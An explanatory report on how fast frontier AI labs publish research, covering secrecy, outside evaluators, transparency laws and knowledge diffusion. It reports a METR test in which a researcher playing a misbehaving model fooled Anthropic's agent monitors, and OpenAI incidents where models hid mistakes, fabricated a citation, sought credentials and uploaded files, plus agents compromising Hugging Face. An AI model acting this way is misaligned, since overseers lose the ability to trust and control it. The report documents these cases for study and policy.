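# Rapid publication of AI labs' research: what the public gains and what it risks

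## What knowledge do AI labs hold, and what does it mean to spread it quickly?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. Their staff learn things that outsiders do not know: how to train a stronger model, what the newest model can do, how it goes wrong, and sometimes a fact about mathematics or computer security that a model has found. For each result, a lab has to decide whether to publish it immediately, publish it later, share it with a few people, or tell nobody. Rapid publication means routinely publishing results immediately or soon after the lab obtains them.

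A case from December 2026, in which two companies published part of a result and withheld the rest, shows how much room lies between those options. While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic independently found weaknesses in part of the cryptography on which internet security depends. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They then issued a joint public statement on December 5, the date of News' *OpenAI, Anthropic identify vulnerabilities in internet encryption systems* (2026). In the statement, they disclosed that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and that the newer US standards for "post-quantum" cryptography do not share them. They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

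### Five kinds of knowledge

**Training methods** are the algorithms, data recipes and engineering knowledge that go into building a model. When a lab keeps them to itself, they are its algorithmic secrets. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) gives some modest examples, such as the best settings for a training run and the code that cleans, labels and loads the training data. Either would save another developer much trial and error, but a reader without a great deal of computing power can do little with them. Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of a frontier model at $10 million to $100 million in 2023 and expected it to rise. Only large technology companies, states and a few rich start-ups could afford that, so a lab's rivals gain most from a new training method at first. More developers can benefit later, because the cost of matching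 any given model falls. By the same paper's figures, training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million when it was new, and an equally strong model could be trained for about $450,000 by September 2022.

**Model weights** are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights, the model's architecture (the plan of its layers and connections) and some easily written code can run the model, train it further for a new purpose, and remove its safeguards. Seger and colleagues note that deleting a single line of code removes the safety filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Weights are also easy to copy and share, since the files usually take up less than 256 gigabytes. In 2023, Meta released the code for its language model LLaMA but gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. Within about a week, somebody had leaked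 the weights to the internet, where they stayed.

In most fields, a publication describes the thing studied, but publishing a model's weights also shares the thing itself. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, Shevlane observes that these researchers build what they study, and that the best description of a model is the model itself. While a scientist who posts photographs of a new beetle shares only knowledge about it, an AI researcher who posts a model so that colleagues can check the results also gives every reader a working system.

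**Capability disclosure** tells outsiders how strong a model is without telling them how to build it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did this in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay that gives the company's internal figures for log-perplexity. This is a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to each token before seeing it. For a passage of N tokens,

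log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(token, given the tokens before it),

so a perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a sample of the company's own code, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from about 37% to about 47%. Labs normally treat such numbers as closely guarded trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

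Readers can use the three numbers to compare, plan and argue, though not to build a model, and a rival did so almost at once. On December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the equivalent curves for Anthropic's Claude models and compared OpenAI's figures with an index of overall capability. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better (lower) prediction score than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a worse capability score (137 against 149). Pachocki had proposed that labs agree on limits to development, based on prediction scores and other measurements, and Kaplan took the mismatch as evidence that the prediction score by itself would make a poor limit. Kaplan also revealed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. That is a fact about how the models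 were made, so this kind of knowledge is not completely separate from knowledge of training methods.

**Risk evidence** consists of test results, incident reports and safety arguments that bear on whether a model is dangerous. It mainly lets outsiders check the developer's conclusions. METR, a nonprofit in California that evaluates AI models, published two examples in November 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the evidence about this risk was also evidence about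 how to build models faster. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

**Findings in other fields** are results that AI systems produce about something other than AI. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began with the model that scored about 0.76. A mathematician can check and extend a published proof without owning a model, paying for computing power, or knowing anything about machine learning. An attacker can use a published software flaw just as independently. How much good or harm a finding does therefore depends on its subject, and very little on the AI that produced it. Most proofs endanger nobody, but the cryptographic weaknesses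 of December 2026 are both mathematical results and a possible means of attack.

This last category may not stay separate for long, because a model's discovery can itself be a better training method. Pachocki reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models, and thinks a rapid series of such discoveries is conceivable as soon as 2027.

### Openness and information hazards

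People who favour spreading all this knowledge usually speak of openness. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) defines openness as releasing all relevant source code and platforms into the public domain, "continuously and as promptly as is practicable", and publishing freely about the algorithms, insights and ideas that the research yields. Because the definition includes speed, a lab that publishes everything after five years would not qualify.

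Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees". A lab can be open to different degrees about its science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Even the most open labs of 2017 fell well short of the maximum, which he illustrated with webcams and microphones that would let outsiders follow research conversations and management meetings live.

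His view depends on the kind of openness. He thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it didn't lead to too much openness of other kinds. METR's redacted assessment is an example of how easily that can happen. Openness about science and code worried him more because it could make the race between developers closer, though he also expected it to bring outsiders into safety work. He noted that helping society prepare requires openness about plans and capabilities but doesn't require technical detail.

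Much of the vocabulary used to argue for caution also comes from Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the actual or potential spread of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Bostrom set aside the harm that false information can do. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be hazardous. So can a general idea, because a capable reader can work out the details. Sometimes just showing that something is possible is enough to help an imitator. Even facts already in print can become more dangerous when somebody draws attention to them.

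By this reasoning, the joint statement on cryptography carries some risk even though it contains no method, because attackers can learn from it that there is something to find. Silence also carries risks. Defenders who hear nothing do not hurry to replace their systems, and Bostrom himself warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices the secrecy may infer that the secret is valuable. In his paper he catalogues ways in which information can do harm and deliberately does not weigh them against the benefits, so calling a result an information hazard does not settle whether the lab should publish it.

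The danger depends partly on who is reading. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, adapted Bostrom's categories to machine learning and asked how much skill a malicious reader would need. Finished software helps people with almost no technical ability or only a weak wish to do harm. Models, code and training data help groups with some skill but no first-rate researchers. Publicity helps people who were already capable of the misuse but had not thought of it. In their example, a public warning that criminals could use voice cloning for telephone fraud might give criminals the idea, but might also be needed to get telephone companies to build defences.

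### What, with whom and how soon

Arguments about openness often go wrong because the word covers several decisions. Ovadya and Whittlestone separate the content of a release from its distribution and its timing. The content might be a running system, the source code, the training data, a trained model, or a paper with more or less detail. The lab might offer it to everyone, to people who apply and pass a check, or to a trusted group. It might release it immediately, on a date that leaves time for repairs, in stages that start with less powerful versions, or after an outside event, such as another team reproducing the work.

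Someone who says that labs should be more open may want the public to see evidence of risks this week, while an opponent may object to letting anyone download the weights of the strongest model. One person could consistently hold both positions. "Rapid" describes only how soon a lab releases something, not what it releases or who receives it.

Labs already share different versions of the same material with different audiences. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has a public version and a private one, which the company shared with METR along with other internal data. Shevlane, borrowing from the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner, calls such arrangements knowledge-control regimes, meaning sets of rules or customs that determine who may see, use, change or pass on a piece of knowledge. Patents and medical confidentiality are other examples. Academic AI researchers have customarily published their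 papers and posted their code, which leaves them with no say over what others do with either.

The three decisions are separate in principle, but the kind of knowledge limits which combinations will last. Meta released LLaMA's weights to a restricted audience, but they became available to anyone. Timing matters too, because a lab that has waited can still publish, but it cannot take back weights it has released, and users who dislike a later safety fix can keep the old version.

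### Using a model without knowing how it was made

Many people use AI only through products, which don't give them access to the underlying technology. When someone uses a chatbot, or writes software that sends requests to a model through an application programming interface (API), the model stays on the company's computers and the user only sends and receives text. The company can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. If it lets customers train the model further, it can inspect the data they supply. Seger and colleagues distinguish this kind of access from holding the weights because the developer's safeguards remain in place.

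People who use a product learn what its model does well and where it fails, so a popular product spreads some knowledge of capabilities even if the company publishes no test scores. They do not learn what data or methods produced the model, and they learn little about unreleased models, such as those that found the cryptographic weaknesses. Similarly, anyone who downloaded the leaked LLaMA weights could run and alter the model, but the files did not include the know-how to train a better one.

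The central difficulty is that a single publication can let more people take part in AI development or check it, and also let more people build something dangerous. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish faced this difficulty over the redactions to METR's assessment. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving out "a roadmap for others to go faster".

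## How much do the labs publish now, and who decides?

Labs make most publication decisions themselves, under internal rules that have become much stricter since 2017. Anthropic, for example, decided which parts of METR's assessment the public could read. Outside evaluators and lawmakers now have some influence, mainly over the evidence about risks that labs publish. Labs still have almost complete control over what they publish about training methods.

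### From open publication to embargoes

For most of the 2010s, large technology companies published AI research almost as freely as universities did. According to Semafor, companies recruited academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing their breakthroughs, which university researchers then built on. In 2017 a Google team published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. OpenAI built its GPT models on that design.

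After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google, which had published several hundred AI studies since 2019, began to worry that its papers had helped a competitor. Early in 2023 it told its researchers that they could publish only after the company had had a chance to use their findings in products, according to a Washington Post report summarized in FOX Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Google also sped up its product launches, which would shorten the wait for some papers.

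OpenAI became more secretive at about the same time. Its website listed 161 research papers going back to 2016, but its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human intelligence, to be so powerful that "it just does not make sense to open-source". He thought everybody would find this obvious within a few years.

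Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory since 2023, went further in 2025. That April, the Financial Times reported that the lab had made its papers harder to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals and had to hold some papers back for six months, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Fortune (2026) says the embargo covers some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that researchers could not publish other papers at all, including some with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models.

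DeepMind replied that it was still committed to advancing AI research, but balanced this against its strategic and competitive interests. It acknowledged that the policy had changed. ITdaily traces the change to DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other large AI research group. Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides* gives a fuller account of the reply, in which DeepMind said that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that, under the new rules, researchers learn early whether they can publish a piece of work.

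The scientists' complaints and DeepMind's reply could both be accurate. A lab can publish hundreds of papers on biology, robotics and the theory of learning while keeping back the few that would help a competitor match its best model. The number of papers is therefore a poor measure of how open a lab is with its most valuable knowledge. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, was worried about the scientific work too, and told The Next Web that she could hardly imagine DeepMind releasing a project as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, so readily under the new rules.

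Strict rules may also drive some staff away from a lab. One anonymous researcher told the Financial Times that a ban on publishing was "a career killer", and some scientists left directly because of it. In August 2026, Fortune reported figures from Zeki, which tracks where AI researchers work. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers noted that DeepMind's position had worsened as it tightened its rules, and suggested that the rules may have made it less appealing. This is fairly weak evidence, because Anthropic, the most popular destination, also keeps its training methods secret. Many of the people who left therefore can't have been looking mainly for freedom to publish such methods.

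### Commercial and safety motives

A lab might withhold a paper to protect its lead or to prevent harm. Outsiders often can't tell which, but the two motives should lead to different choices over time. A lab that cared only about safety would withhold instructions for an attack but eagerly publish evidence that its own model was unsafe. If it cared only about its business, it would withhold anything that helped a competitor or embarrassed the company, and would stop caring about secrecy once the product was on sale.

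Google's 2023 rule looks commercial by this test, since building a finding into a product first doesn't make it less dangerous. Much of what the Financial Times reported about DeepMind looks commercial too. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers said the lab held back work in which Google's models performed worse than others, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. According to ITdaily, the lab held back the work on OpenAI's models because it didn't want to seem hostile. Neither restriction protects a training method, and both keep the public from learning how capable models are or how they fail, which is what outsiders most need to know to judge risk.

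Sutskever argued for secrecy on safety grounds, but in the same interview he said competition was, at that point, the more important reason for withholding details of GPT-4. He expected safety to become more important later. OpenAI's technical report on the model had given both reasons.

The commercial case for secrecy is unusually strong in AI because patents protect so little. A drug company can publish a discovery and still stop others from selling it. The AI researcher Nur Ahmed told *Science*, in an article quoted by Roughly Daily, that AI companies have learned they often gain little from disclosing a technical advance. In the same article, Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, said that Google patented parts of the transformer but that probably nobody pays Google for it. Companies also have a legal motive for secrecy, according to FOX Business. They train models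 on huge quantities of internet text, some of it copyrighted, so a company that describes its training data may be helping people who want to sue it.

By 2026 safety and competitive motives for withholding research had become even harder to separate, because some labs regarded a faster race as a danger in itself. A lab with that view can cite safety whenever it withholds something that would help a competitor, as McCandlish did when he defended the redactions to METR's assessment. He may well have been right, but outsiders could not confirm it without seeing the redacted material.

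### What the public still gets

One way to measure openness is to count papers. *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a preprint posted on bioRxiv in July 2026, covers all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. Its authors include John Ioannidis of Stanford, who studies how science works. The preprint counts journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints with a company researcher as first or last author, which usually indicates a leading role. It found 2,077 publications, 1,389 peer-reviewed and 688 preprints, according to an account from *Science* reproduced by Roughly Daily. More than half of the companies had none. All the unicorns together produced about one in every thousand AI papers published in 2025.

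The top 5% of firms, or about 16 companies, received more than 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, which employs roughly 4,500 people, only eight researchers had written five or more of the qualifying papers.

These numbers are less informative about frontier labs than they appear. Many AI unicorns sell products that run on somebody else's model and never set out to do research. The study excludes Google because it is not a startup, as readers of the preprint pointed out on Hacker News, but Google has probably published more than any company in the sample. Those readers also noted that older papers have had longer to collect citations, so OpenAI's large share may partly reflect work from its more open years. The study also leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where labs now announce much of their work. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging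 Face, which hosts AI models and data for download, told *Science* that the choice between journals and blogs matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check and extend its work.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index addresses Ghosh's question more directly. Researchers at Stanford and other universities use it to score large AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, computing power, models and effects on society. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, training computation, and what happens once people start using the models. The researchers changed some of the companies and questions between editions, so part of the drop may come from those changes. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) also concludes that the industry is withholding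 key information.

Labs have meanwhile begun to volunteer facts they would once have kept private. In one week of September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a report on their own models, both covered in Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. Anthropic disclosed that Claude led 26% of its research and development, up from almost nothing in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it took the work from a general instruction to a finished result while a human mainly reviewed it. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering inside the company at any given time, and 6% to 12% of its computing resources went to safety monitoring. OpenAI described six previously unreported incidents from the past six months, in which its models had, among other things, hidden mistakes, made up a citation, sought credentials without permission and uploaded files to the public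 internet.

These reports were informative, and neither would help someone much in building a model. But each company chose its own subject, so readers can't compare their rates of automation or of incidents. Readers also can't tell whether OpenAI's six cases were all the serious ones or a selection. Scripps News notes that OpenAI called its effort voluntary because the industry has no common standard for such disclosures. Both companies later released figures on pretraining progress, also voluntarily.

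In the unicorn study, Chinese firms consistently published more papers than American ones, and leading Chinese developers also let anyone download their models' weights. Moonshot AI, for example, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Releasing weights does not guarantee good safety practices, though. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies. Two of them, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, are known for releasing weights, and the third was xAI. The grades cover much more than disclosure, so they don't show that these companies hid evidence of risk, but they are a reason not to treat downloadable weights as a substitute for that evidence.

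### How outside evaluators get information

An evaluator such as METR can learn much more than the public, because a lab can show it secrets under a confidentiality agreement. The largest attempt so far to do this across several companies is METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. METR assessed the risk that humans might lose control of models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, METR got technical access to each company's models and reviewed non-public information about their capabilities, their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) and the measures to control them. It then wrote a private report for each company, as well as the public one.

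METR also worked inside Anthropic, where one of its researchers spent weeks with access to internal systems, testing the software that watches Anthropic's AI agents for severe misbehavior. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR (2026) explains in its June progress report that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitoring. The exercise shows that an evaluator can find a weakness in a lab's defenses and tell the public about it. Outsiders could not have found this weakness by reading published papers or using Claude as customers.

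This arrangement has limits even when everybody cooperates. Participation was voluntary, so METR could not examine a lab that declined. The pilot covered loss of control but not misuse, such as using a model to plan a biological attack. METR also had to rely on the companies for much of its evidence.

A later investigation shows how much that reliance can matter. In 2026, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models went out of control and set off a hack that compromised Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI to investigate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they had planned to finish in two days but took six, spread over three trips. The researchers noticed gaps in the data, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip. Less experienced or less persistent investigators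 could have left after two days without knowing their record was incomplete.

OpenAI then reviewed the report and redacted non-public information. METR and Redwood also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings, praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. However, they acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A lab can therefore influence a report without vetoing any of it, because the evaluators hope to be invited back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, made the same point to Reuters, saying that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

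### Who approves the evaluators' reports?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But on October 13, Reuters reported that in private negotiations, both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as October 5, according to two people familiar with the talks. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

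The companies' main worry, according to the same people, was that evaluators working inside a lab would carry its secrets to a competitor. The parties discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator from working inside two labs at the same time. A contract that Reuters saw already went further, forbidding evaluators to publish confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry, but in AI the facts about danger are often confidential, as they were in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

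Anthropic said it was inaccurate to describe all its discussions with evaluators as an attempt to gain significant control. It had told previous evaluators that they would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, however, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides built a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

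These replies only partly settle the dispute. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and new evaluators have the least reputation to rely on if they disagree with a lab. OpenAI's redactions could still remove the evidence behind a conclusion, though readers who know about major redactions can at least trust the report less. Anthropic had also chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as the first evaluator to work inside Anthropic before the two had agreed on what Faculty could see and how it would report.

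Labs have good reasons to want credible evaluators. OpenAI describes outside testing as a protection against self-confirmation, a company's tendency to believe its own results. But an evaluator that the lab chooses and can dismiss has little power to demand more, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the evaluation field's independence and the state of its science. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter in which evaluators set out minimum conditions for their work: independent control of findings, broad access to labs and protection from retaliation.

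### What the law requires

Lawmakers have started to take some of these decisions away from the labs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased model weights, and use outside assessors. When they release a new model above the computing threshold, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

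The company may redact trade secrets from these documents, along with anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, which now includes a company breaking its own published safety framework.

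Some of the most useful information that companies must report under SB 53 goes only to the state. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office will publish anonymized summaries of them once a year, starting in 2027. Officials may therefore know about a dangerous unreleased model long before the public does.

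The computing threshold may be a bigger gap. California's SB 53 requires developers to report on a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations, and Kaplan says most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer. The law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. If Kaplan counted the same way, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish a risk report for most of its new models, including some of the strongest. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, and it would still need a safety framework if it had trained even one model above the threshold. But a competitor that needed equally little computing power could choose to publish much less.

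New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law more closely. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

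The European Union asks for more, but the public sees only part of what it collects. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta declined to sign. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. The law presumes that these include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers who sign that chapter must give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They have to publish summaries only to the extent that the public needs them to assess or reduce the risks, and they may leave out commercially sensitive information.

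Europe is also the only one of the three that requires developers to document how they trained a model, including their main design choices and the reasons for them, and to give that record to the AI Office on request. The public gets only a summary of the training content. It shows roughly where the data came from, but not how the developer cleaned, mixed or used it, and those steps involve much of the know-how. In California and New York, a company can comply fully without telling anybody how it trained its model. In effect, lawmakers in all three places let the public see some of the evidence about risk but treat training methods as the company's property.

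More rules may follow in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to draft stronger recommendations on AI safety, according to Scripps News. That same month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments that Trump has called "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

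The accord could therefore bring outside reviewers into companies that have had few. But Reuters found that the accord's text did not specify how the reviews should work. A company could hire an auditor on time and still insist on approving the auditor's report before anyone else reads it.

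## How fast does AI knowledge spread when the labs keep quiet?

Publishing a result changes when other people learn it. If a rival would have worked out a training method in six months, a paper saves that rival six months, but a rival that already uses the method gains nothing. Likewise, a lab that withholds a dangerous finding protects the public only until someone else discovers, copies or steals it. Judging a decision to publish therefore requires a rough estimate of how long the result would otherwise have stayed secret, and from whom.

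The evidence is thin and comes mostly from a few famous models. It suggests the best-equipped competitors catch up within months. People outside the big companies have waited between a few months and about two years for an equally good model they can run themselves.

### Independent discovery and the case of GPT-3

The most detailed history is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that the think tank Rethink Priorities completed in late 2022. It covers GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, and eight similar models. For each model, the researcher estimated the completion date, cost and team size, then examined what had helped or slowed the developers.

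DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, only seven months after GPT-3, but it took 23 months for anyone to release the weights of a model as good as GPT-3. That model, Meta's OPT-175B, was also the first successful deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had tried and failed. Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that, in those two years, every publicly known model of this type came from a company with more than $10 million and a focus on machine learning, sometimes working with a university or a state body.

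OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a paper, so imitators mainly lacked computing power, and after that expertise, rather than ideas. A typical project spent roughly 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, while the raw training text cost well under $1 million. Rethink Priorities put OpenAI's total computing bill, including experiments and failed attempts, at about $49 million. Two years later, Meta paid about $6 million, partly because chips had improved, and needed a core team of 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25. Money could make up for some missing skill. With a computing budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven labs had the talent and hardware to repeat GPT-3, but with about $10 million, a team of around four experienced people might have been enough.

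Publicity about what GPT-3 could do did the most to speed the spread of AI knowledge, followed by sponsored computing power and then free software for training large models. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but they seem not to have been convinced that such a model would be useful or that making it larger would bring predictable gains. This weakens the case for treating capability disclosure as harmless, because the demonstration appears to have influenced OpenAI's strongest rivals more than the technical details did. The effect is probably weaker today, since every frontier lab now expects gains from bigger and better-trained models, but a surprising new kind of capability could have the same effect again.

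Rethink Priorities also considered what would have happened if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor its earlier paper on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power. It estimated that another group would have taken about six months to discover what was in one or the other, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 18 months. This is one researcher's judgment about something that did not happen, and the width of the interval is probably the most informative part of the estimate.

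Companies' silence also makes it hard to see how fast knowledge spreads. By the same study's estimate, DeepMind could have published its Gopher paper nine months earlier, so for much of that time outsiders would have thought that nobody had overtaken GPT-3. In a newer case, the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026, the public learned that two labs had such results only when both chose to announce them.

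### Working backwards from a rival's product

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. A reasoning model works through a problem in many written steps before it answers, and it learns to do this well through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI showed what the models could do but did not publish the details of how it trained them.

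The recipe was valuable. IT之家 reports that in figures Jared Kaplan released in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same prediction score (about 0.904) but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of an overall capability index. Most of that difference must have come from what OpenAI did after the first stage of training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends and created the original index, found that the best score has risen 14 points a year since o1-preview appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason in this way.

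In November 2024, about two months after o1-preview, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba each released a preview of a reasoning model. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with downloadable weights and a published account of its training. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1's training took about 4 × 10^24 operations and o1's perhaps ten times as many, though the figure for o1 is little better than a guess. The newsletter compares such episodes to the four-minute mile, which other runners put in the effort to match once one had shown it was possible. It also gives an example from biology, where a small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months, despite limited public information.

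On this evidence, OpenAI's secrecy kept the basic method from its fastest public imitators for at most about two months, and from everyone else for about four. After that it protected very little, because anyone could read DeepSeek's R1 paper. When several labs are able to discover something, it stays secret only until one of them discovers and publishes it.

I would not assume that every secret spreads this fast, and neither should a lab. Reasoning gave a much larger boost than most innovations do, according to Epoch AI, so rivals had an obvious reason to look for it. A trick that cuts training costs by 10% leaves no visible trace in the product, so competitors may not know there is anything to find, and secrecy could protect it for much longer.

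### Staff who change jobs

Researchers who change jobs take know-how with them, including which experiments failed, even if their contracts forbid them to take files. Epoch AI lists job moves and gossip among the ways methods spread, and gives the example of people who left OpenAI for the French company Mistral. According to Zeki, a quarter of the people who recently left DeepMind went to Anthropic, which suggests that a lot of knowledge moves between the largest labs this way. GPT-3's imitators were short of expertise as well as chips, so a few well-chosen hires could help a lab more than many published papers.

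Researchers don't move evenly between labs, however. Early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Job moves therefore probably spread secrets quickly among rich American labs and more slowly to everybody else. Publication would reach everybody at once, so it would help most the developers that can't afford to hire researchers from the leading labs.

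### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, on answers from a stronger one, the teacher. The student's developer needs only access to a product, not a paper or the teacher's weights. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and ended up with 10,750 examples for training a model made by Alibaba.

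Distillation passes on some of the teacher model's abilities but does not reveal how the teacher's developer built it. It also works less well with smaller students. In Epoch AI's comparison, DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a competition mathematics test. Among smaller models trained on R1's outputs, one with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Students tend to do better on the skills their developers targeted than on general knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold, which was roughly the disadvantage many Chinese labs faced.

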